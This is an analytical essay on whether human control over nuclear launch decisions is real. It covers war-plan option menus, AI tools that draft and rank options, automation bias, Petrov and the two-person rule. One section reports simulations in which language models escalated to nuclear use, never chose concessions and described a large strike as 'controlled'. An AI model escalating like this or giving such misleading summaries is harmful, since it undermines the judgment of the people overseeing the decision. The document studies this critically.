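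By Burr's account, the structure of the options did not change fundamentally until the late 1970s, more than 15 years after Shoup's question. By then, the Nixon and Carter administrations had pressed for limited strike options. But Burr cites studies by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which found that even the most precise attacks on Russian nuclear forces would kill many civilians through fallout.

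Having more options can make a president more likely to use nuclear weapons. If the only option is an enormous strike, the president may decide against using them at all, whereas a small strike may look usable. Supporters of limited options hoped they might stop a war before it destroyed everything. Nobody has tested that hope, and an adversary might not recognise a small strike as small. But a leader who can choose only between a huge attack and none has little room to act on their judgment of what the situation requires.

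### Careful judgment, or judgment about the wrong crisis

A plan made in advance probably reflects better human judgment than a strike improvised by a frightened group of people in seven minutes. Over 18 months, many people can argue about a target, check that one weapon will not interfere with another and look for ways to spare civilians. GAO learned that limits on collateral damage could keep even an important installation off the target list for a particular option. Civilian officials also discussed proposed guidance with the planners to find out how they would interpret it.

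The argument against deciding in advance is that planners have to guess what the war will be like. In November 1989 the Pentagon began a major review of the targeting process, and within weeks communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe. The review took until May 1991. Planners could make small revisions to the plan during the year, but they left significant changes for the next annual edition because officials feared that earlier changes could make the current plan "unworkable". An assumption about Poland made carefully in early 1989 could be badly wrong by the end of that year, while the plan containing it was still in force.

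These two views differ mainly over whether the leader's judgment enters the plan early enough to matter, and less over the value of planning. One sign that it does would be a record of a president changing the plan, for example by sending an option back or accepting a lower probability of damage in return for fewer deaths. A briefing on a finished plan is weaker evidence. Officials told GAO that the president had received SIOP briefings in 1989 and 1990, but they did not say whether he changed anything.

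Briefings can still affect a leader deeply. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* recounts that Kennedy, dismayed by a study of nuclear war, told his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race." The next war plan nevertheless kept the enormous strikes.

Exercises could provide better evidence if presidents took part, but Lowther and McGiffin report that they generally do not. A useful exercise would include a crisis that fits none of the prepared options, so that the president had to ask for a new one and the staff learned how long it took to write. If it took two days, the menu would bind a president in a surprise attack but not in a slow regional war.

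The number of outsiders who examine the assumptions also matters. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) reported that very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the SIOP, and that fewer still understood how planners turned guidance into targets. Burr thought it possible that no civilian official had seen the complete plan. For SIOP-62, the evidence favours the critics, because informed people found its faults in time and the plan went ahead anyway. Current practice is harder to judge because the public evidence on reviews is old and mostly concerns the Cold War plan.

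### What happens to the menu when software prepares it

In 1960 the Air Force argued that Strategic Air Command should write the war plan partly because it had powerful computers. A Navy investigation then found that the command used them for less than 5 per cent of its targeting work and that people did the rest by hand. Software could now do far more of this work.

In remarks published by the Arms Control Association in July 2026, Kimball said some advocates think automation could help commanders make selections, "up to and including the president". He warned that the added speed might weaken human oversight of both the plans and the decisions. Shanahan points to an earlier stage, where staff might use language models for "problem scoping and mission analysis". A staff that defines the problem as how to destroy an enemy's missiles will write different options from one that defines it as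 how to end the war.

If software that generates options is given only a library of nuclear strikes, it will not suggest a conventional strike, a message to the enemy or a six-hour delay. Officers might read ten well-written options without noticing that another was missing. SIOP-62 similarly lacked an option for a war without China, and it took Shoup, looking at a chart of Chinese deaths, to ask about one.

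Ranking keeps every option on the list but affects which one a hurried reader takes seriously. Suppose software gives an option one point for each percentage point of damage expectancy and subtracts one point for each million expected deaths. A large strike with 90 per cent damage expectancy and ten million deaths scores 80. A smaller strike with 70 per cent and 300,000 deaths scores 69.7, so the large strike comes first. If the programmer subtracts three points per million deaths instead, the large strike scores 60 and the smaller one 69.1, so the smaller strike comes first. Waiting causes no damage and no deaths, so it scores zero and comes last both times, which means the programmer has ruled it out as the top option, perhaps without meaning to.

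Software narrows the menu when it drops options before anyone sees them. In this example, a filter that removed every option below 80 per cent damage expectancy would leave only the large strike. GAO found no minimum damage expectancy that every option in the 1991 plan had to meet, so such a filter could add a rule that no official had approved. In ChinaTalk's interview, Vaddi imagines AI advising that some targets "aren't as important for the political objective you have". This could spare many lives, but the software would need an up-to-date statement of the objective. If the president had decided an hour earlier to seek a ceasefire, software still using the old objective might keep the wrong targets.

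The description of an option matters too. Software could summarise the smaller strike as "destroys 40 military sites" or as "kills 300,000 people", and both could be true. If its estimate of deaths counted only those from blast, as the planners' estimate did in 1960, the figure would be too low. A president might then reject an acceptable option or choose a terrible one, even though the screen had shown every option.

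Software could also add options to the menu. Shoup's question was hard to answer because removing China meant reworking the timing of a huge plan. A modern program might do that in minutes and show which aircraft would face more danger. In peacetime, planners could use such a tool to draft options for crises they had not considered, and they would have time to check the results. For this to work, reviewers would need to see which options the software had rejected and why, as well as its preferred list. A separate difficulty is how much of that list a leader can absorb in a few minutes.

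### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the King's College London study that AI Frontiers mentions, examined how language models behave when they choose the actions themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

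On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received only verbal descriptions of them. To simulate the confusion of war, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one.

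At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for a battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. In 76 per cent, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule turned it into all-out war, although some of Payne's footnotes describe both outcomes as choices.

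The models never chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, although these were on the menu throughout. The mildest action they chose was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all actions. Software that recommended only what these models chose would never have suggested a concession.

Deadlines also made a large difference. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 meant the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in games without a stated deadline and 900 in games with one. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of time and scenario. Still, a tool that writes moderate options in a test without a deadline might write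 different ones when the prompt mentions incoming missiles.

One game also shows how an option's description can mislead. GPT-5.2 chose an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign" of several tactical strikes and called it "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A leader who read only that summary might not realise how far up the scale the action was.

Simulations from 2024 had broadly similar results, but they tested models that are now several generations old. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis and found that the models were significantly more aggressive and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

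All of this is weak evidence about tools that a military might use. Under Payne's rules, whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A side lost some of its forces in nuclear combat, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. A model that made concessions would have been playing badly. The set-up also included assigned personalities, including an unpredictable leader who liked dramatic gestures, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again.

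Payne partly answers this objection by noting that the three models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules alone cannot explain the results. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how often any of the models would recommend a nuclear strike to real officers. No people played the same games for comparison. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested.

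A fielded tool would also do a different task, perhaps matching weapons to targets or drafting three options for a staff to edit, and it might not be a language model. Good behaviour in a game would be equally weak evidence that such a tool was safe. A more relevant test would give the tool the staff's real task several times, with different deadlines and wording, and have experienced planners write their own options separately. The testers could then count the planners' options that the tool left out.

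## What a leader can judge in a few minutes

By the time a president sees the list of strike options, other people have judged the warning and planned the strikes. The president must choose between a few short descriptions, trusting officers who may be relying on software. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, estimates that a US president could have less than 20 minutes after a launch is detected to decide whether to retaliate. Blair's timetable leaves about seven of those minutes for deliberation.

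Higgins warns that giving a person the final decision may not be enough to stop an AI mistake, because automation bias can make people hesitate to overrule the system. Whether a president would hesitate depends on what they can find out in the few minutes available.

### What the president hears and can ask

The president works mainly from a spoken briefing, the menu and whatever officers add during the call. Many useful questions take only seconds to ask, and a competent staff could answer most of them. But the answers come from the same people and equipment as the briefing, so the president has to take part of each answer on trust.

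| Question the president could ask | What the president could not check |
|---|---|
| Has radar confirmed the satellite warning? | Whether the same software interpreted both |
| What do you mean by "high confidence"? | Whether the officers have judged the chance of war correctly |
| How many people would this option kill? | The assumptions in the casualty model |
| Is there anything else I could do? | Which options planners or software dropped earlier |
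| What do we lose if I wait ten minutes? | How many weapons and communication links would survive |

A president who hears only a casualty total would not know which causes of death it includes. Briefing documents described by the National Security Archive show that war planners in 1977 used a computer program called COBRA to estimate deaths from possible responses to a surprise attack. President Carter took part in a nuclear crisis simulation that October. COBRA counted deaths from blast, initial radiation and six months of fallout, but the description mentions neither fire nor later famine.

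The leader's condition matters too. Knight-Boyle lists John F. Kennedy's strong pain medication and Richard Nixon's heavy drinking among the concerns about leaving the decision to one person.

### How a briefing steers the choice

A stated level of confidence can change people's minds even when it has no bearing on the case they are judging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

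The cadets did so in 8.5 per cent of cases when the text described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 per cent when it said the adviser was still in testing. The researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the description did not help the cadets tell good advice from bad. Outside an experiment it makes sense to trust a well-tested adviser more, but nobody can test a warning system on real nuclear attacks, so "high confidence" may sound better founded than it is.

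A recommendation can act as a default, even though the US holds fire unless the president gives an order. The president can accept the STRATCOM commander's recommendation in one sentence, but rejecting it means finding a reason and perhaps an alternative. Amoroso and colleagues describe "anchoring", the tendency for later judgments to stay close to a starting point, which in their case is the machine's advice. They also note that an operator who overrides a machine may be blamed if that goes wrong, whereas one who follows it can blame the machine. A president who rejected the military's advice and then lost several cities would face similar blame.

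A countdown makes it harder to think beyond the recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, mostly automatic thinking and slower, more analytical thinking. Under time pressure, people often accept the first answer and ignore information not in front of them. The clock's label also matters, because "time left to decide" could make the president think they must act before it reaches zero. The label "time until we may lose the missiles in silos" would remind the president that the submarines could still retaliate afterwards.

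Leaving an option out of the briefing also affects the choice. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University. More people decided not to launch when the list of options explicitly included not launching. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that briefers must give the option not to launch "equal visual and audio support".

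The order of the options can matter even when the list is complete. For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), researchers asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States would eventually win but could end sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. The researchers randomly varied how many civilians would die in the strike they offered first, then asked everyone to choose again with both strikes available.

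| Strike offered first | Chose it over continuing the war | Chose either strike once both were available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million civilian deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |
| 100,000 civilian deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |

Both groups ended up with the same three choices, but support for a nuclear strike was about eight percentage points higher in the group that had first considered killing two million people. Many people in that group described the smaller strike as "better". A briefing that began with the largest strike might similarly make a smaller one seem moderate.

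The account in the final paper is more cautious than the earlier one in Scientific American, which called this a decoy effect, where adding a clearly worse option makes another look good. In the final paper, adding the larger strike to the smaller one hardly raised support. The big change came from adding the smaller strike to the larger one.

Expected American losses also strongly influenced the answers. Support for the smaller strike was 13.8 per cent when the scenario gave no figure for military deaths and 50 per cent when it predicted 40,000. Losses are a legitimate reason to change one's mind, unlike the order of the options. But the respondents were members of the public answering online about using nuclear weapons first in a conventional war. A president deciding whether to retaliate against incoming missiles might respond differently.

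### The virtual-reality study

Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at a peace research institute in Hamburg, imitated the president's position more closely in The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays a US president who learns of an incoming attack. They collected data from Princeton University students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

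In the VR simulation, an officer takes the president to a secure room after an alarm, and a clock counts down from 15 minutes. In the script quoted in Salisbury CND's *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, a voice from Strategic Command warns that without a decision before zero, "we will lose our entire ICBM force", meaning the long-range missiles kept in silos. The president then receives three recommended attacks, the smallest of which would kill 5 to 15 million people. IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from Kütt's institute, gives a range of 5 to 45 million deaths across all the options.

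Researchers ran one experiment and two controlled observations. Most participants chose an escalatory option and very few declined to retaliate, according to The Guardian's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. They felt unsure about what was happening but under pressure to decide. A seminar announcement from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security says the results cast doubt on whether any president would meet "the basic expectations of rational decision making" during an incoming strike.

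That conclusion goes further than the public evidence. "Most" and "very few" are not launch rates, and the data archive's page for the transcripts from *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) lists no related publication. The participants were not presidents, and they knew that nobody would die. The script also combined a countdown, a warning of loss and three recommended strikes, so we can't tell from the overall result how much each contributed. Still, the study comes much closer to the real decision than an online survey, and it suggests that many people will pick from the list they are given even when they doubt the situation.

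### A test for nominal control

Control is nominal when a person formally decides but could hardly have decided otherwise. One can test for this by asking whether a different judgment by this person would have changed the outcome, and whether the person had grounds to judge differently.

A US president always passes the first part of the test, because there is no launch without an order. The second part is harder, because if a false warning produces the same convincing display as a real attack, the president can refuse to launch but can't tell which one it is.

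A simple measure captures this ability to distinguish:

D = P(refuse given a false warning) − P(refuse given a real one)

P means probability. A leader who refuses to launch after 10 per cent of false warnings and 10 per cent of real ones has a D of 0, so this leader does not tell the two apart. A leader who refuses after 70 per cent of false warnings and 5 per cent of real ones has a D of 0.65.

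| Leader | Refuses after a false warning | Refuses after a real warning | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually follows the briefing | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Never launches | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Distinguishes, but leans towards launching | 70% | 5% | 0.65 |
| Distinguishes, but leans towards holding back | 95% | 30% | 0.65 |

D measures only how well a leader tells real attacks from false alarms, not whether retaliation is right. The leader who never launches has a D of 0 but will never start a war because of a false alarm. The last two leaders have the same D, yet the one who leans towards launching would launch after 30 per cent of false warnings and the other after 5 per cent. A leader might also believe that an attack is real and still refuse to kill millions of people in response, which lowers D even though it may be the right decision.

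The information on display limits D. Suppose that 80 per cent of false warnings look exactly like real attacks, and the other 20 per cent contain a visible flaw that no real attack would show. Even a leader who spotted every flaw and launched in all other cases would have a D of only 0.20. More time with the same display would not raise D. The leader would need new evidence, such as a report from a sensor with different weaknesses.

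Nobody can measure D from real nuclear attacks, but an exercise could estimate it by mixing false warnings with real ones without telling participants which were which. A precise estimate would take many runs. With 20 warnings of each kind and the 70 and 5 per cent refusal rates above, the margin of error would still be about plus or minus 0.22. The public accounts of the virtual-reality study do not compare responses to false and real warnings, so they cannot be used to estimate D.

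### Do trained people follow a machine's advice?

Automation bias lowers D by making a leader more likely to accept a false warning. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right, also lowers D by making the leader more likely to refuse after a real warning.

The West Point cadets showed less automation bias than other people their age. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. The comparison group came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which used the same aircraft task. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice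 only, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, but these figures may be misleading. The 236 cadets each did five easier tasks, and four of the nine versions of the task included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. The paper's count is close to that, at 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change. If so, some of what the paper calls algorithm aversion was cadets keeping a correct answer.

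Identifying an aircraft in a survey is also very different from judging a nuclear attack. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The public was surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI may explain part of the difference between the two groups. The experiment could not test another kind of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm.

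A larger experiment found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel with a realistic copy of an AI system for choosing military targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's output reduced the aversion. That would be an improvement only if the explanations helped people accept good recommendations without also making bad ones more persuasive.

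The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes an Australian simulation study that likewise suggests people may give an AI tool's output no weight.

Real accidents have involved both kinds of error. Chatham House cites the US Patriot air defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

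These findings suggest that officers won't always defer to a machine. But there is reason to expect more deference in missile warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Officers might come to trust warning software in this way after it had correctly identified missile tests and space launches for years, and it might then make its first serious mistake in a crisis.

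### Twenty-second checks in Gaza

Some of the starkest claims that humans had control in name only come from a conventional war. Amoroso and colleagues relay 2023 and 2024 reports by +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, based on anonymous sources in the Israeli military. The reports describe AI systems, including one called Lavender, that proposed bombing targets in Gaza for people to approve or reject.

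One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person Lavender had marked was male. The source added that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". According to the same reports, Lavender made what the military regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases, sometimes marking people with a loose connection to militant groups or none.

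If that account is accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked as militants were marked in error. A reviewer who checked only a person's sex would catch any women among the 100, but would be as likely to approve a wrongly marked man as a correctly marked one, so D for men would be 0.

According to a legal article in Justice, the Israeli military holds that AI tools do not change the principle that "only a military commander can make the final decision to deploy military force". Kahn and colleagues also dispute the reports that operators had only seconds to decide. Citing a 2024 Washington Post article, they call that claim "likely incorrect". They attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept.

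The dispute over the 20 seconds matters because a longer review might have caught more errors, but the principle in Justice does not settle it. A commander can make every final decision and still rely on a check that could not reveal a mistake. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human judgment came before any particular target appeared, when the commanders chose how much error to accept.

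Part of the reported pressure came from the organisation. Sources told +972 that target production had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. That may explain why Israeli personnel could distrust AI in an experiment while others reportedly approved AI-generated targets in seconds during the war. Kahn and colleagues also argue that an army can order its staff to trust a system too much even if none of them is biased towards machines.

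A president faces no daily quota and may have to make this decision only once. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) examines how AI targeting systems shape people's responses to recommendations and how they increase the scale and speed of attacks. The effect on people's responses is more relevant to a nuclear decision. The Gaza reports are therefore useful evidence that a human check can become a formality, but they cannot show how likely this is in a presidential briefing.

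### Leaders who wait, doubt or refuse

Leaders can wait, distrust the briefing or decline every option, and no officer can make a US president launch. Kos and Gibbons (2025), in *A Sobering Duty*, studied each president's experience with the nuclear command system. They found that existing war plans generally horrified presidents, who often relied on nuclear threats but tried to avoid using the weapons. Presidents consulted advisers but did not always follow their advice. Ordinary people can resist the options too. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, about 70 per cent of all preferences were for continuing the ground war.

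Waiting can greatly improve a leader's judgment if it brings new evidence. In the earlier example, the display limited D to 0.20. Suppose the president waits for radar, which finds nothing after 90 per cent of false warnings and 5 per cent of real ones. Refusing to launch whenever radar found nothing would raise D to 0.85. On Blair's timetable the radar data arrive before the president has to decide, so a president who did not answer immediately could use them without needing extra time.

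A leader may also have good reasons to distrust a warning that officers don't know about. For example, a president who had spoken to the other side's leader an hour earlier might know that a deal was close. The president could be wrong about the other side's intentions, but this evidence would at least come from outside the warning system.

A president needs no special information to decline every option, and declining completely prevents a launch based on a false alarm. Supporters of deterrence would object that an enemy who expected a president to refuse might be more willing to attack. But a president who refuses to launch on warning can still retaliate later, if enough of the nuclear force and its command system survives.

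The historical record gives only limited reason to hope that leaders would do these things in minutes. Being horrified by a war plan in peacetime is different from rejecting its options with only minutes to decide. The 1960 false alarm never reached the president, so it does not show how he would have responded. McDermott (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that the fate of the planet depends on a "collective delusion" that leaders will remain fundamentally rational.

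Presidents have more experience of serious decisions than the students in the virtual-reality study, and more confidence in overruling generals. But presidents generally do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president might have had no more practice at this decision than those students. Very few of the students reportedly refused.

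## The officers between the sensor, the leader and the weapon

If most leaders would choose from the list in front of them, a lot depends on the officers who could notice a mistake before or after the choice. Some judge what the evidence shows or what the president should hear. Others only verify, for example by comparing a code in a message with one in a safe. The rest pass on what they receive. The table lists the main US roles in the order a warning and a launch order would reach them.

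| Role | Task | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Warning-centre crew | Judge | Report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| NORAD commander | Judge | Decide whether the sensor information is valid |
| Conference participants | Judge and pass on | Decide whom to call, add information, advise if asked; no veto |
| STRATCOM commander | Judge | Recommend an option; question an order and refuse it if illegal |
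| Officers who authenticate and transmit the order | Verify and pass on | Reject a wrong code; no say on the merits |
| Launch crews | Verify and carry out | Reject an invalid message; no say on the merits |

Nearly all the judgment comes before the president decides. Afterwards, most people in the process check only that the order is genuine, and an order based on a false warning would pass that check. Counting everyone involved therefore exaggerates how many people could stop a mistaken launch.

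### Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983

In the best-known case of an officer stopping a false warning, a Soviet early-warning system reported in September 1983 that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. According to Chatham House, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the warning because he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He did not report an attack. Sunlight passing through clouds had set off the warning.

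Petrov's first reason, the small number of missiles, was strong evidence of a false alarm if his assumption about American plans was right. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with about five missiles, but 90 in 100 false alarms would show so few. Seeing five missiles would then divide the odds of a real attack by 90. If an attack was 9 per cent likely based on the alert alone, its probability would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

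Petrov's assumption that a real attack would be larger could have been wrong. American presidents had been asking for smaller strike options for years, so a five-missile attack was conceivable. If the same fault had produced two hundred missiles on the screen, his only reason to doubt the warning would have been his distrust of new equipment.

How much Petrov's decision mattered is open to dispute. Chatham House credits him with having "saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation", and Orlando's low opinion of his superiors supports that view. Both judgements depend on what other people would have done. If Petrov had reported an attack, war would have followed only if his superiors believed him, the leadership acted without waiting for radar confirmation, and someone gave the order. If each step had an even chance, the risk of war would have been one in eight. If each had a 90 per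 cent chance, the risk would have been about 73 per cent. Even one in eight is a terrible risk, but it means that someone else might have stopped the launch.

Petrov received an official reprimand for not following protocol, which required him to pass the alert on rather than judge it himself. His case is good evidence that an officer near the sensors can catch a machine's error, but weak evidence that officers in a warning system will reliably do so, since Petrov broke the rules to do it.

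### What a commander could refuse

Kehler, who led STRATCOM from 2011 to 2013, testified about refusing a president's order at a November 2017 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). He described three duties: to give military advice, to raise concerns, and either to follow a legal order or to refuse an illegal one. In answer to Senator Ben Cardin, Kehler said he could disobey a president who ordered a nuclear first strike that failed the legal test of proportionality.

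Senator Ron Johnson then asked what would happen if a commander told the president he was not ready to proceed. Kehler said he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former senior Pentagon official, suggested that the president could tell the defense secretary to order the commander to comply. If the commander still resisted, the president could replace either of them, though McKeon expected "a real constitutional crisis".

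Four days later General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, took up the same question at the Halifax International Security Forum (2017). He said that if an order was illegal, he would tell the president so, the president would ask what would be legal, and the two would work out other options. "It's not that complicated," he said. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that Hyten and President Trump had discussed such a scenario. In the transcript, Hyten says only that "we talk about it", and "we" could just as well mean Hyten and his own staff. According to a commentary published with the transcript, his answer leaves the same uncertainties as Kehler's testimony.

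The witnesses at the Senate hearing could not name a precise legal standard either. Senator Todd Young asked whether an officer should refuse only if no reasonable person could think a strike necessary or proportionate. McKeon knew of no such strict test, and Kehler could not describe the standard from memory. Both expected experienced officers and their lawyers to settle the question by discussing it.

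The Intercept's *U.S. Generals Might Stop Trump From an Illegal Nuclear Strike* (2017) raises the objection that an order can be legal and still be disastrous. This is especially true of a response to a false alarm. Kehler testified that once warning of an attack arrived, commanders would turn to a "playbook" that lawyers had already reviewed for legality. A president misled by bad data would pick an option from that playbook, and the STRATCOM commander, with the same data, would see the order as lawful self-defence.

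The duty to refuse illegal orders offers more protection against a president who suddenly demands a strike than against a mistaken warning. Feaver expected many people to question a president who woke the military to order a strike. But if the military had woken the president with a warning, he thought all the witnesses expected the system to carry out the order.

Kehler could imagine saying "Wait. Stop" even when time was short, but he would have had to say it quickly. On Blair's timetable, officers in the Pentagon command centre authenticate the president's order and send it to the crews within about three minutes.

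### The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule, nobody may work alone on a nuclear weapon or its critical components. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) gives the purpose as ensuring that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since replaced that instruction. Separate Air Force safety rules also require both people to know enough about the task to notice if something goes wrong.

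In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers compare the code in a launch order with a code in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. If the codes match, the officers put their launch keys into slots too far apart for one person to reach, and turn them together. A second crew in another launch centre must do the same before the missiles can launch, so a launch takes four keys. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer must agree that the order is valid, and the order contains the combination of a safe that holds keys they need.

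These procedures make it very hard for a rogue officer or a forger to launch a missile, but they don't test whether a launch is wise. An "incorrect act" here means a departure from procedure, such as turning a key without a valid message. The crew's message does not include the evidence of an attack, so the crew would follow the same steps whether the president was responding to a real attack or to a false alarm, such as a radar echo from the moon.

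The rule applies to everyone in the process except the president. At the Senate hearing, Tom Udall suggested that a second official, such as the vice president, should have to approve any nuclear first strike. Unlike a launch officer, that person could ask whether the strike was justified. McKeon doubted it was wise to dilute the commander-in-chief's authority, and Feaver warned that such a law would raise constitutional questions and must not weaken deterrence. Udall's proposal covered only first strikes, so it would not have applied to a launch in response to a warning.

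### Harold Hering's question

In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training as a Minuteman crewman at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He had served several tours in Vietnam with the Air Rescue Service. During a class, he asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president".

The Air Force took Hering out of training. He never got an answer that satisfied him and asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". He appealed, and at the board of inquiry the Air Force argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975.

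General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to turn the keys. Hering denied this and insisted that he would have followed the order, though with a troubled conscience if nobody had told him what checks there were on the president. Their disagreement leaves unclear whether the Air Force removed an officer who might not have launched or removed a willing one for asking a question.

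The Air Force had a reasonable argument for keeping the decision away from launch crews, who sit underground without the intelligence, sensor data or legal advice needed to judge a strike. McKeon told the senators that the system protects a 23-year-old lieutenant from having to make such a grave decision. In *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (2017), Kehler explained that he and other senior leaders had to resolve legal concerns on the crews' behalf, so that crews could have "complete confidence" in an order.

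But this arrangement works only if someone above the crews can judge the order and stop it. Hering was asking whether anyone could. The codes let a crew verify that the president gave the order, but not that he was sober, sane or well informed when he gave it.

### When officers hold launch authority themselves

Pre-delegation lets some officers do far more than verify. A president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, such as when they cannot reach the president, so that an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by destroying Washington first.

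Dwight Eisenhower issued secret instructions of this kind in 1957, giving the authority to a few senior officers. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote that Admiral Felt in Hawaii held it for part of every day, because his links with Washington regularly failed. Felt in turn delegated it to commanders in the western Pacific who often lost contact with Hawaii, so it spread to many more officers.

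John F. Kennedy left the instructions in place, and Lyndon Johnson approved a similar version in 1964. From 1965 NORAD also had some authority, under severe restrictions. One plan provided for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or left him out of reach, regardless of who was responsible or whether the attack was nuclear. In 1968 Johnson changed it to a limited response against the country responsible.

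Current US policy on pre-delegation is secret. Blair wrote that Bill Clinton quietly rolled back pre-delegation in about 1993, but in 1998 sources told the Washington Post that some elements remained. In 2016 a State Department advisory board reported that there was no pre-delegation, but said that arrangements for when nobody could reach senior leaders "might be an exception". Fiona Cunningham, a scholar of Chinese nuclear strategy, thinks pre-delegation to China's submarines cannot be ruled out either.

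Feaver told the senators that pre-delegation may frustrate an enemy's plan for a first strike, but makes it more likely that someone "confused in the fog of battle" will use a weapon. An officer with this authority has to judge both that the attack is real and that the president cannot be reached, and could mistake a failed radio link for the president's death. If software reported both the attack and the loss of contact, the officer would be the human in the loop but might have no independent evidence of either.

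### The arithmetic of several reviewers

Adding reviewers can reduce errors enormously, provided that they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three officers review each false alarm, any of them can stop it, and each catches 80 per cent. An alarm gets through only if all three miss it:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

Now suppose the officers use a shared display that misleads all three in half the cases. In those cases every false alarm gets through, and in the other half 0.8 per cent do:

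0.5 + (0.5 × 0.008) = 0.504, or about 50 per cent

The same weakness affects two sensors whose data pass through one faulty program. More reviewers hardly help, as the table shows.

| How often the display misleads everyone | False alarms that pass three reviewers | False alarms that pass ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.8% | Almost none |
| 10% of cases | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| 50% of cases | 50.4% | 50.0% |

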